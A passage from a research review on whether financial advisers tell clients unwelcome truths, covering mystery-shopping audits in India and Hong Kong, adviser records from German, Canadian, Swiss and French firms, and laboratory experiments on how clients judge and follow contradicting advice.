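Agents seemed to start from what the client could afford. When clients needed term insurance and had heard that it was good, agents who recommended term offered them about 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 rupees a year. Agents who recommended whole life to the same sort of client proposed about the same premium, 28,000 rupees, for less than a quarter of the cover.

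Some agents contradicted clients rudely. One asked a shopper who wanted term insurance, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" Others said term insurance was not for women, or was only for government employees.

Some of this advice may have been honest. The official study guide for Indian agents contained the false claim that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) add a survey of agents and attribute the poor advice to limited knowledge of the products as well as to commissions. Agents selling for state-owned insurers were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to include term insurance in their recommendations, and the researchers could not tell whether those agents knew less or were exploiting customers' trust in the government.

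### What made the Indian agents more candid

Competition helped in one situation. When a client needed term insurance but had heard good things about whole life from a friend, 9% of agents suggested term. When the client had heard this from a rival agent, 19% did. These numbers are small, at about 7 visits out of 75 and 11 out of 57. Anagol and colleagues suggest that the agent could show competence by offering something the rival had not. Agents may also find it easier to tell clients that another salesman is wrong than that they or their friends are. Mentioning a rival made little difference to the advice other clients received, and the agents again mostly added term insurance to a whole life policy.

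In another 217 visits, all the shoppers wanted term insurance, but some said they knew the different types of policy and others said they found insurance confusing. Agents' recommendations included term insurance for 27% of the knowledgeable shoppers and 18% of the confused ones. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is in the direction that the models of naive clients predict.

In July 2010, the Indian regulator made agents disclose their commissions on a type of policy linked to the stock market. When shoppers asked about these policies, agents recommended them in 83% of visits before the rule and 56% afterwards. Agents mostly switched to recommending ordinary whole life policies, whose commissions they still did not have to disclose. They recommended term insurance about 1% of the time in both periods.

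### Who gets the agreeable advice in Hong Kong

Agents who treat knowledgeable clients better must guess who is knowledgeable, and they may guess from the client's sex. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, sent undercover men and women to all 65 local financial advisory firms in Hong Kong. According to finews.asia's *Do Financial Advisors in Hong Kong Take Women as Fools?*, the researchers used 32 shoppers, half of them women, and randomly assigned them traits such as high or low confidence, high or low risk tolerance, and a preference for investing at home or abroad.

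The researchers counted advice as poor if it consisted only of individual securities or only of local ones, since either leaves the client badly diversified. By this standard, 40% of advisers gave poor advice, according to the researchers' summary on the website of HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where Bhattacharya teaches. At financial planning firms, women were more likely than men to get poor advice. Fox Business' *Women get worse money advice from financial advisors than men* reports that, in an early version of the study, advisers steered 37% of women and 14% of men into undiversified investments. There was no such difference at securities firms, but their advice was worse overall.

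Women who seemed confident, willing to take risks or keen on local investments were especially likely to get poor advice. Telling a woman who preferred local shares to buy them looks like catering. The researchers explain the pattern by statistical discrimination, or judging a person by the supposed average of a group. The Business Standard's *Women given worse financial advice than men* reports their view that advisers think women are more likely to buy when the recommendation matches what they already wanted. If that is right, advisers cater selectively, to the clients they expect to be least likely to notice. But the shoppers recorded only what advisers said, and the researchers inferred the advisers' reasons from a model that fits the pattern.

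### Shopping trips by European regulators

European authorities have used many more mystery shoppers than these academics but have learned less about candour. For a study published by the European Commission (2018), the consultancy Deloitte examined how people buy investment funds, life insurance and private pensions. The study covered 15 countries and combined desk research with extensive mystery shopping, according to Latham & Watkins' *Commission Publishes Study of EU Market in Retail Investment Products* (2018). Consumers had plenty of products to choose from but struggled to compare them or to get independent advice. Regulation Tomorrow's *Study on the distribution systems of retail investment products* (2018) adds that the cost of similar products varied widely between countries.

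The study helps show how hard it is to find an adviser without a conflict of interest, but it offers less evidence on what such an adviser would say, because it focused mainly on products, prices and access. Clients who cannot easily find independent advice also have little chance to show whether they would pay for it.

An earlier Commission study sent shoppers on 1,200 visits in 27 countries and judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues point out that the study treated recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as unsuitable because it considered them too risky. Under ordinary financial theory, a diversified portfolio should contain some shares, so an adviser could fail this test by giving advice that the Boston researchers would have considered good.

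Financial regulators also use shoppers to check whether firms follow the rules. France's markets regulator, the AMF, has done this since 2011. Its *First mystery shopping campaigns under MiFID II* (2019) describes visits to 11 retail banks after new European investor protection rules took effect. The European insurance regulator, EIOPA, published the results of its first coordinated exercise in 2025, covering savings products sold as insurance in eight countries. Huertas (2025) notes in *EIOPA publishes results of its first mystery shopping exercise* that the findings rest mainly on the shoppers' own perceptions. That method probably warrants some caution, since most of the American shoppers would have gone back to their advisers.

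### First meetings, with nothing bought

Nearly all this evidence comes from first meetings, when an adviser has most to lose by annoying the client, who can simply leave. A tactful adviser might praise the employer's shares in the first meeting and suggest selling them in the third, and this could partly explain the supportive first reactions in Boston. Records of real meetings at banks cover longer relationships. But the Boston advisers criticised index funds straight away. The Indian agents tried to close the sale on the first visit, and many people buy life insurance after one conversation, so the first meeting is all the advice they get.

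The shoppers also never had to decide whether to take the advice. No shopper in Chennai bought a policy during these visits, so the researchers could not see whether correcting a mistaken customer would have lost an agent the sale. The Indian agents acted as though it would, and they probably know something about their customers from selling insurance for a living. But they could be wrong, or right only about customers who have never met a candid agent.

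## Records of real advice meetings and advisers' own investments

Banks and brokers keep records of real clients, who often stay with an adviser for years and have to decide whether to buy. German records became unusually detailed in January 2010, when the law began requiring written minutes of every advice meeting, listing the products discussed, the final recommendation and the reasons for it.

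### Clients with ideas of their own

*Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) uses the minutes of 16,933 meetings at a large German bank between 2010 and 2013. The meetings involved 6,204 clients and 429 advisers, and produced about 25,200 buy recommendations. The median client was 65 and had about €40,000 invested at the bank.

The researchers searched the minutes for phrases such as "client insists" and "own research", then checked by hand that the client had named a particular investment. One client wanted to put €18,000 into a Jamaican bond. Another wanted an investment because their son had it. About 8% of clients proposed a particular investment at least once, and these proposals led to just over 2% of the recommendations.

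The bank told its advisers to recommend from a standard list of actively managed funds, many of them its own, and 59% of all recommendations came from that list. Advisers were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend a fund from the list to clients who brought their own investment ideas. They were especially likely to recommend individual shares to clients who brought an idea and already owned a lot of individual shares, although these clients probably most needed to diversify.

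Clients with ideas ended up with portfolios about 8% more volatile than those of other clients with the same stated appetite for risk, but earned no more. Their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility, was about 0.06 lower, against an average of 0.45. Yet in the bank's customer survey, they were just as willing as other clients to recommend the bank to friends.

Hackethal and colleagues compare these advisers to doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a viral illness because the patient asks for them. The drug does nothing against a virus, but a doctor who refuses may lose the patient. The comparison fits the advisers' motive quite well, because they had little personal reason to push one product over another. They earned a nearly fixed salary, with at most 10% of monthly pay depending on things like branch results and client satisfaction. The comparison fits less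 well for what the adviser could recommend instead. A doctor who refuses antibiotics can recommend rest, which is free and correct. The bank's standard list contained no index funds, and an adviser who talked a client out of the Jamaican bond would probably have suggested one of the bank's own mixed funds, which cost 2.28% a year on average.

A candid adviser would have told both groups of clients about cheaper funds, so the advisers who departed from the list were not abandoning candid advice. Outside the bank's own mixed funds, the clients with ideas got slightly more expensive funds than everyone else, so they were not trying to save money.

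The 12-point difference may also exaggerate how much the advisers gave in to clients. About 500 clients had ideas that led to about 500 recommendations, so each of these clients made roughly one recorded request in four years. If such a client received five recommendations, one request for something off the list would produce a gap of about 12 points, even if the adviser gave their usual advice the rest of the time. Advisers may also have argued against a request before agreeing to it, which the minutes might not show because they list only the products discussed, the recommendation and the reasons for it. And an adviser who fears a complaint has a good reason to write down that a risky purchase was the client's idea.

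The minutes help with one weakness of the undercover studies, which covered almost only first meetings. The German advisers were no more likely to cater to a client they had just taken over than to one they already knew. If anything, they usually started a new relationship with the standard list.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

The German bank chose most of the products, so its records reveal little about what the advisers themselves believed. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) had better data on advisers' beliefs in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*. Two large Canadian firms gave them trading records from 1999 to 2013 for almost 500,000 clients and more than 4,000 advisers, including most advisers' personal accounts.

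These advisers sold mutual funds on commission. The funds in their own accounts cost 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients. If they had recommended expensive active funds only for the money, we would expect them to have bought cheaper investments for themselves. Like their clients, they traded often, chased returns and diversified too little. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than passive investments with similar risks.

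An adviser might buy a bad fund just to be able to tell clients, "I own it myself." To test this, researchers followed more than 400 advisers after they stopped advising. With no clients left to persuade, they still chased returns and bought expensive active funds. While they were working, they would have earned about 0.75% a year more by copying their clients' portfolios, the opposite of what we would expect if they had knowingly sold bad funds and kept the good ones for themselves.

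Advisers' own investments are the best evidence that they share their clients' errors, so paying them by the hour would probably change little. Clients did not seem to avoid advisers who bought costly and poorly diversified funds for themselves. These advisers had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues.

The source of advisers' beliefs is less clear. People who think picking funds works are more likely to want a job doing it, and firms that rely on commissions have reason to hire them. A change in how firms earn money could therefore improve advice slowly by changing who becomes an adviser, even if no individual adviser's beliefs changed.

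*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, also reports that advisers acted on a conflict of interest. It looked at funds that typically paid the adviser a 5% commission at purchase. Clients who sold such a fund early paid a penalty, which shrank each year and disappeared after about seven years. When the penalty ended, advisers tended to move the client into another fund, almost always of the same style. The switch could earn the adviser a new commission but had no obvious benefit for the client.

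In that draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues compared how well advisers' pay and beliefs explain which clients chased returns. Differences in pay explained 0.4% of the variation, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%. That favours beliefs, but the comparison is tilted a little against pay. All these advisers earned commissions, so if commissions tempted them all equally, the effect would hardly show in the differences between them. Canadian financial firms also supplied the data and some of the research funding.

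### How much of a portfolio comes from the adviser

If advisers mostly catered to clients, clients of the same adviser should have quite different portfolios, because their opinions differ. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) examined about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers. Age, income, stated risk tolerance, financial knowledge and other client traits together explained 12% of the variation in the share of a portfolio held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. For home bias, client traits explained only 4%, and the adviser explained a further 24%.

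Foerster and colleagues tested whether advisers influence their clients' portfolios or like-minded clients and advisers find each other. They followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. The clients had not chosen to switch, so the new adviser probably caused the change.

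Advisers' own holdings strongly predicted what they chose for clients, which suggests that catering played a limited role in the basic mix of a portfolio, at least among these clients. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, found a similar tendency in an online experiment that asked professionals and ordinary people how much fictional investors should put into risky assets. Both groups responded sensibly to the investor's circumstances, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their answers. Commissions cannot easily explain this influence, because no sale depended on the answers.

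The Canadian clients paid about 2.5% a year in total for barely tailored advice, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a target date fund. In an earlier version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) estimated that having an adviser raised the share of risky assets in a household's portfolio by 30 percentage points. They estimated that this raised expected returns by 1.8% a year, but the extra fees took nearly all of the gain.

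### The same client with and without advice

People who use advisers differ from people who don't, so the two groups are hard to compare. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this problem by comparing trades that the same client made with and without advice at a large Swiss bank.

Advised share trades did worse than those clients made on their own, especially when the adviser had made the first contact. But advice reduced several biases. Clients diversified better and favoured local companies less, although their preference for Swiss companies did not shrink. They also became more willing to sell at a loss, which reduced the disposition effect, investors' usual preference for selling shares that have gained and keeping those that have fallen.

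Telling a client to give up on a losing share is a fairly clear case of candour, and these advisers seem to have done it. It was also profitable for the bank, because selling one share and buying another means two trades. In *Financial Advice and Bank Profits*, Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2015) found from the bank's internal accounts that it earned more from advised trades than from the same client's other trades. Advised trades were larger and more often involved the bank's own funds or structured products, packaged investments whose payoff depends on other assets. The advisers' bonuses depended partly on the fees their clients generated.

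These profits suggest a conflict of interest, but the advisers may also have liked the products. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no records of the advisers' own investments. Clients also chose when to talk to an adviser, and some may have called because they had already decided to sell a bad share. Even clients who took advice made three-quarters of their trades without it.

### Hiding losses from the adviser

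A change at a French broker allowed a better test of whether advisers reduce the disposition effect. In January 2018 the broker removed purchase prices, gains and losses from its advisers' screens but left them on clients' screens. Andries, Bonelli and Sraer (2024), in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, studied trades by 7,494 of the broker's clients from 2016 to 2021.

They measured the bias by dividing the proportion of gains that clients sold by the proportion of losses they sold. A client who sells 15 of 100 shares that have risen and 10 of 100 that have fallen has a ratio of 1.5, while an unbiased seller would have a ratio of about 1. Before the change, the ratio averaged roughly 2 for clients without an adviser and 1.5 to 1.6 for those with one, so advisers appeared to reduce the bias.

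But when advisers could no longer see the gains and losses, the ratio fell to about 1.1 among clients who spoke to them several times a month, while it stayed near 1.5 among clients who seldom called. So the advisers had apparently made the bias worse by using this information, and the simple comparison with unadvised clients was misleading. The new screens also showed a rating of each share's recent momentum more prominently, but Andries and colleagues found that this did not explain the result.

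They could not tell why the advisers had behaved this way. The advisers may have gone along with clients who hated to accept a loss, or they may have hated it themselves. The firm also suspected that advisers avoided recommending a sale at a loss because it might make them look incompetent. An adviser who cannot see the loss can recommend selling without having to bring up anyone's mistake.

Clients did not punish the firm for giving advice that indulged them less. Compared with clients who seldom called, those in frequent contact put more money into their accounts, and about one fewer per thousand left each month. They may have been pleased with their returns, which rose by about 0.2% a month, although not after adjusting for risk. They were probably not rewarding the firm for candour, since it had not announced the change.

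### Which records separate the explanations

Comparing the same adviser before and after a change in pay is the cleanest way to isolate a conflict of interest. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives* makes this comparison at a firm that overhauled its pay policy because of MiFID II, the European Union's revised investor protection rules. Clients quickly brought in more money and moved it towards the funds that now paid their advisers better. New clients, trusting clients and those who knew less about finance responded most. An adviser's opinion of a fund is unlikely to change just when the pay for selling it changes, so neither sincere error nor catering can easily explain the clients' response.

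That result is compatible with the Canadian one. An adviser can sincerely believe in active funds and still choose which active fund to recommend based on the commission. Removing the commission would then lead the adviser to recommend better active funds, but not to stop recommending active funds.

Advisers' own investments are the best evidence that mistaken advice is sincere, but only where advisers are free to recommend what they like. The German bank would have expected even an adviser who privately owned index funds to sell from the list.

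Catering is the hardest to detect in records because clients choose which opinions to bring. Those who brought ideas to the German bank were more often men, took more risks and made more trades without an adviser, so some of their extra volatility would probably have occurred anyway. The undercover studies could assign opinions at random, but their clients never bought anything. A firm could measure catering better by recording an adviser's recommendation both before and after the client expresses a view.

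## Experiments on how clients judge advice that contradicts them

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign the advice each person hears and observe how people react when it contradicts them. Schoar and Sun did this in 2012 with 521 people from the Boston area, in laboratories at MIT and Harvard. The latest version of their paper is dated December 2025.

Participants first ranked seven parts of an investment strategy by importance. Schoar and Sun classed those who favoured diversification and low fees as pro-passive, and the rest as pro-active. Each participant then watched a short video in which an actor playing an adviser recommended either index funds or active funds. Real advisers had helped with the scripts. About half heard advice that contradicted their views.

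Participants then rated how far they agreed with the advice, from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.4, and contradicting advice scored 0.64 points lower than agreeable advice, which implies ratings of roughly 6.1 and 6.8. On the whole, participants still agreed with advisers who contradicted them. The index fund video also scored about 0.6 points higher than the active one, so recommending the better strategy helped an adviser's rating about as much as agreeing with the client did.

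The advice also changed people's minds. Participants repeated the ranking exercise, which Schoar and Sun scored from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive). Pro-active people who saw the index fund video moved about 3 points further towards passive investing than those who saw the active video. Pro-passive people who saw the active video moved about 1.6 points towards active investing.

Finally, participants chose one of six portfolios, knowing that they might win $3,000 invested in it. Among pro-active participants, 81% chose an index fund after the passive video, compared with 25% after the active one. Schoar and Sun estimate the effect at about 58 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the actors. Bad advice also had a large effect. Among pro-passive participants, only 49% chose an index fund after the active video, compared with 94% after the passive one.

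This choice was easy to influence, though. Each active portfolio had an index portfolio with about the same risk and past return after fees, so participants didn't have to give up return or take more risk to follow the advice. They also chose within minutes of the video and had no existing investment to give up. A client who has held an employer's shares for twenty years would probably be harder to persuade.

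### Who changes their mind

Schoar and Sun also tested participants' financial knowledge with eight questions and compared those who got at least six right with the rest. Both groups responded strongly to good advice. Among people who favoured active investing, those who scored well moved 2.8 points towards passive investing after the index fund video, and the rest moved 3.3 points.

The groups differed much more in their response to bad advice. When pro-passive people watched the active video, high scorers moved only 0.85 points towards active investing, while low scorers moved 2.3. Low scorers also gave similar ratings to all the advice, whether or not it agreed with them. They were nearly as easy to mislead as they were to correct, which supports the explanation that many clients cannot recognise good advice. The ease of correcting them also weakens one excuse for catering, because clients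 with little financial knowledge may be less likely to reject a correction than advisers fear.

Confident people were harder to persuade. Schoar and Sun measured confidence by how highly people rated their own knowledge compared with what their test score would predict. Someone one standard deviation more confident than average moved about 15% less towards the advice. Confident people also agreed less with advice that contradicted them, especially if they had scored well on the test. These effects are modest, but they suggest that candid advice influences the most confident clients least.

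The participants were younger and much better educated than the American public, and they had volunteered for a study about financial advice. The university setting may also have made the actors seem more credible. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the estimate of participants' overall willingness to listen.

### Telling clients how the adviser is paid

In some videos, the adviser began by saying they earned a flat fee that did not depend on sales. In others, the adviser mentioned a commission or did not discuss pay. Participants rated the flat-fee adviser's advice 0.55 points higher than the commission adviser's. They also moved 1.7 points towards the flat-fee adviser's recommendation, compared with 0.94 towards the commission adviser's.

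The difference in ratings was clear only among people who knew less about finance. They may have used the adviser's pay as a clue because they could not judge the advice. Unlike the naive clients in the fee model, these participants took commissions into account, at least after an adviser mentioned them at the start of the video.

Participants could also prefer the flat-fee adviser without having to pay the fee. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson found that disclosing conflicts of interest helps laypeople make better decisions when unbiased advisers are also available. But laypeople seemed to be poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so the market may not supply enough of it.

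### Agreeing first

Advisers can get clients to accept contradiction more easily by agreeing with them first, and can get clients to accept bad advice the same way. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, tested this online with 1,274 Australians. Each participant watched two actors give conflicting advice on four topics and chose whose advice to follow on each. Correct choices earned entries in a prize draw.

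Two topics were easy: paying off credit card debt and merging several retirement accounts. The other two, diversifying a share portfolio and choosing an index fund, were harder. The wrong advice on diversification was to put all the money into one large company. The wrong advice on index funds was to avoid the cheap ones because "you get what you pay for".

Most people already knew the right answers on the easy topics, so an adviser who got these right was also agreeing with them. When the easy topics came first and last, participants judged an adviser who was right only on those to be about as trustworthy and competent as one who was right on all four topics. They judged an adviser who was right only on the hard topics much less favorably, although each of these two advisers gave two good recommendations and two bad ones. The published version, *First Impressions Matter* (2018), reports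 that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad.

It makes sense to distrust an adviser who gets an easy question wrong, but mistakes on hard topics did worryingly little to reduce clients' trust. This may help explain why the Boston advisers praised a client's strategy before recommending something else.

Candid advisers could use the same order, starting with what the client already knows to be true. But this would not help if the client is certain but wrong, because the client would count a correction as the adviser's mistake. The experiment barely tested that case, since most participants were right about the easy topics.

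Participants were also about five percentage points more likely to choose an adviser labelled "Certified Financial Planner", a genuine qualification. When people ranked such titles in an earlier test, the next most popular was a fake one, "Master Financial Planner".

### How unclear advice comes to look good

A model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson could explain these results. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a follow-up experiment with 2,003 Australians.

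In the model, the client starts with a belief λ, the probability that the adviser is good. A good adviser gives good advice with probability s, and a bad adviser does so with probability 1 − s. If the client hears advice that is clearly good, the new belief is

λs/(λs + (1 − λ)(1 − s)).

Agnew and colleagues set s at 0.75, so clearly good advice triples the odds that the adviser is good, and clearly bad advice cuts them to a third.

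A rational client who cannot tell whether advice is good keeps the same belief. A biased client in the same position counts the advice as good if λ is above one half and as bad if λ is below. In the model, this happens because the client's memory is limited, so they have to classify the advice immediately and cannot set it aside to judge later.

Suppose a client starts with λ at 0.6 and hears two unclear pieces of advice. A rational client's λ stays at 0.6. A biased client counts both pieces as good, so λ rises to 0.82 after the first and 0.93 after the second. The table also shows a biased client who starts at 0.4, and what happens if the adviser then makes an obvious mistake.

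| Client | Starting belief | After one unclear piece of advice | After two | After an obvious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Biased, starts favourable | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Biased, starts doubtful | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The favourable biased client would have to see three obvious mistakes before falling to 0.33, the level the rational client reaches after one. The two biased clients hear the same advice but become almost certain of opposite conclusions.

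Agnew and colleagues estimate that about 63% of their participants learned in this biased way. They inferred this from four choices per person and an answer about fees, so the estimate is more informative about the group than about any individual. They also assumed that everyone was either fully rational or fully biased. Still, allowing for biased learners improved the model's predictions, including for participants whose answers they had not used to fit it.

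Unclear advice mostly helped advisers in this experiment because people started out trusting them. Even participants who said they distrusted financial advisers had an initial trust level (λ) of about 0.75 to 0.79, by the model's estimate. Candid advisers could benefit from this trust as much as bad ones.

The researchers then asked whether participants would pay for an hour with one, both or neither of the advisers. Each participant saw a single price between A$50 and A$750. Participants were more willing to pay an adviser they thought was good, and those who had paid for advice before were also more willing to pay.

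In one worked example, after one clear piece of good advice, a client would pay A$176 more for the preferred adviser than for the other. After three unclear pieces, a biased client would pay A$214 more, while a rational client would still pay A$176 more. The increase is 22%, although Agnew and colleagues report 18%. The dollar amounts are doubtful because the study's formula gives figures a hundred times larger.

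The answers suggest that biased clients value a favourite adviser more over time, but because nobody paid anything, they do not show what clients would actually spend. In another analysis of the same participants, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that those most vulnerable to paying a poor adviser were younger, more trusting, more impulsive and less financially literate.

### Choosing between an agreeable source and a reliable one

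Clients can avoid contradiction by choosing an adviser who shares their views, but that choice does not prove that they want flattery. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) show that the best choice between biased information sources depends on how they are biased. A rational person should choose the source that leans towards what they already believe if biased sources give false reports, but the one that leans the other way if the sources instead leave information out.

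Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of mostly blue balls. Before guessing, they had to consult either a blue-leaning or a red-leaning expert. Experts who knew the colour reported it truthfully, and those who did not know it always named their favourite.

When both kinds of expert were equally likely to know the answer, participants correctly chose the blue-leaning one 66% to 70% of the time. When the red-leaning experts were informed 70% of the time and the blue-leaning ones 30%, most people preferred reliability to agreement, and only 24% of choices went to the blue-leaning expert.

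Some of them even took this too far. With eight blue balls out of ten, the red-leaning expert was more reliable but useless. Even if that expert said "red", the ball had about a 55% chance of being blue, so the best guess was still blue.

Those participants knew how reliable the experts were, which clients seldom do. In *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020), participants had to work it out. People in Britain answered eleven questions about economic policy and saw how two computerised advisers answered them. One adviser gave academic economists' consensus answer 85% of the time. The other always gave the most popular answer among ordinary people in an earlier trial, which was right for six of the eleven questions.

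Participants knew that one adviser was much more accurate, but not which one, and they earned more if they picked it. Most chose the adviser who gave the popular answers, and lost about 40% of what they could have earned. Many knew how this adviser chose its answers, and could have worked out that the less accurate adviser would probably agree with them more often. When participants later saw the correct answers one at a time, they changed advisers slowly, and some never did.

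In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found no such preference when people bought advice with real money. Their 307 participants in Toulouse also guessed the colours of balls, this time from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right only half the time. The first piece of advice was free, the next cost 5 points, and a correct guess earned 500.

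This experiment tests Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument that advisers look more competent when they confirm what clients expect. When seven of the balls are green, an adviser who says "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect, against 38% for one who says "blue". A rational participant with one adviser should therefore buy more advice only after hearing "green". Participants instead bought advice about as often after either answer and bid similar amounts for it. About half did not change their opinion of the adviser.

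Part of the explanation may be that people don't care much about the colour of a ball. The economics questions were about people's own opinions, and many clients have opinions about investments too. The British result is therefore probably a better guide to how a client with a favourite stock would choose an adviser. But Bregolin and colleagues show that advisers should not assume they will lose business every time they contradict a client.

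Other people's reviews may not help clients choose better. In an experiment described in an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from several advisers. They overestimated how good the advisers were, despite dealing with each one repeatedly. Leong (2017) found that giving people realistic expectations at the start removed this optimism, and that showing them star ratings from earlier participants increased it.

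### Disliking advice and ignoring it

In Schoar and Sun's Boston experiment, participants rated advice lower when it contradicted them. They found the adviser about equally likeable in either case, at least after a video of a few minutes.

Participants also said whether they would return to the adviser with their own money. Those who knew more about finance were less willing to return to an adviser who recommended active funds. But pro-passive participants were no more willing than the comparison group to return to one who recommended index funds, even though they rated that advice more highly. Schoar and Sun conclude that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. One possible reason is that a client who has learned to buy a cheap index fund sees little need for another meeting.

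So clients can dislike advice that contradicts them and still follow it, or follow good advice without giving the adviser more business. An adviser who judges candour only by how pleased clients seem will underestimate how much it helps those clients. But the people in these experiments had already agreed to listen, whereas investors offered unbiased advice can turn it down.

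## Offers of free and unbiased advice

In 2009 a large German online broker offered free investment advice that carried no commission to about 8,000 customers, chosen at random from its several hundred thousand active customers. The offer was close to a pure test of demand. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) recorded who accepted and what they did next.

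The broker sent the offer to the mailbox inside each customer's account and phoned those who did not react. The advice came from a commercial program that searches for a more efficient portfolio, meaning less risk for the same expected return. These customers had plenty of room for improvement. In the years before the offer they had trailed the market by about 6% a year after adjusting for risk, according to the researchers' German account in Forschung Frankfurt (2011), a university magazine. It also gives the average portfolio before the advice and the average one that the program recommended:

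| | Clients' own portfolios | Recommended portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Individual shares | 53% | 27% |
| Index funds traded on an exchange | 4% | 10% |
| Other funds | 26% | 57% |
| Bonds | 4% | 0% |
| Everything else | 13% | 6% |

Clients who followed the advice completely would have cut their share of German stocks from 52% to 31%, according to the researchers' English summary, *Good Financial Advice* (2011). (That figure presumably includes stocks held through funds.)

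The recommended portfolios did better, at least for a while. LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* cites an early draft of the study that runs to March 2010. The recommended portfolios returned 24.8% on average with a volatility of 9.6%, against 21.2% and 15.0% for the clients' existing portfolios. Markets were recovering from a crash, so the extra return may have been luck, but the lower volatility is what diversification should produce.

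The advice was unbiased in the sense that nobody earned more by recommending one product than another, but it did not necessarily meet the standard of a diversified, low-cost portfolio. Most of the money would have gone into funds other than index funds, so a client who cared about yearly charges had some reason to hesitate.

### Few accepted, and fewer acted

Only 385 of the 8,195 customers, or about 5%, accepted the offer. They were more likely than the rest to be men, and were older, richer and more financially sophisticated. They had also been customers for longer and had earned better returns. The customers with the worst records, who stood to gain most, were less likely to accept.

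The researchers' accounts differ on how many clients acted on the advice. *Good Financial Advice* reports that most followed none of it. Forschung Frankfurt reports that about half carried out some of it, and a presentation by Hackethal and Inderst (2015) gives the number as 220 out of 400. The average advised client carried out less than 20% of the recommendations, and no client carried out all of them. If 5% of clients accept the offer and carry out a fifth of the recommendations, the offer achieves about 1% of the changes it could have made.

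More than a third of the advised clients traded against the advice, buying securities that were not on the list and selling ones they were advised to keep. Some of this may have been habit rather than defiance. Before the offer, these clients had been turning over 70% of their portfolios every year, so anyone who kept trading as usual would have bought many securities that were not recommended.

Clients who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios, and the portfolios of the least sophisticated clients improved most. Those who accepted the offer but ignored the recommendations would have gained even more by following them.

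The famous 5% figure is weak evidence about candour, because the customers who refused never heard the advice and so could not have been reacting to being contradicted. Only the 385 who accepted learned of the program's recommendation to sell about half of their individual shares. Their response, which was discouraging, is better evidence on candid advice.

In the Boston laboratory, by contrast, most people who favoured active funds chose an index fund after a short video. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a similar willingness to follow advice in an experiment on pension portfolios. Participants were randomly assigned one of two quite different recommendations from general-purpose language models, and their final choices moved substantially with the advice. The advice mostly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns for that risk.

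The most likely reason for the difference is that the German clients had to sell investments they had picked themselves, which meant admitting they had chosen badly, and then work through a list of orders.

### Other reasons to refuse

These customers had chosen to invest on their own, through a broker that had never offered advice before. In a survey, more than 80% of German private investors said they consult an adviser before investing, so the broker's customers were an unusual group. Some of them may have had an adviser at another bank. A much larger share of ordinary bank customers might have accepted the same offer.

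Clients may not have complied because the advice required so many changes. It would have replaced 75% of their portfolios on average, and the researchers accept that some clients may have found the full list too complicated or cumbersome. But these clients turned over 70% of their portfolios in a year, so they were willing to trade heavily, though perhaps only on their own ideas. The size of the changes also cannot explain why the other 95% refused the advice, because they had not seen the list.

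Suspicion could explain much of that refusal. Most people would expect a sales pitch from a broker who phones to offer something free for a limited time, and they would have been partly right, since the free period introduced a new service. The offer also opened in May 2009, and LeCompte points out that investors had just suffered dramatic losses and may have had little confidence in brokers' competence or motives. The advice was free of conflicts, but a customer reading the message could not easily check that.

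If so, the fourth explanation for missing candour applies, which is that clients cannot tell good advice from bad. Honest and dishonest advisers look the same to them when both offer free advice.

The poor compliance of those who accepted is harder to explain away. Any suspicion they had did not stop them from taking part, and they were wealthier and more knowledgeable than the average customer. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that unbiased advice is necessary but not sufficient to help private investors. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, at least for these clients, but it is doubtful that it is necessary, because the Oregon savers seem to have gained from brokers who were plainly biased.

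### Advice people ask for or pay for

The broker's customers had not asked for advice, and that probably mattered. Sprenger (2016), in *Financial Literacy*, reviews earlier experiments on taking advice. Gibbons, Sniezek and Dalal found that people are more likely to follow advice they have asked for, and Gino found that people give more weight to advice they have bought than to free advice.

Sprenger then ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose financial products such as bank accounts and credit cards, and earned up to €3 for each good choice. Some could buy a recommendation first. People who knew more about finance bought less advice. But once they had advice, they were no less likely to follow it than other participants, even when it was only moderately good. Sprenger attributes this to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people use something because they have already paid for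 it.

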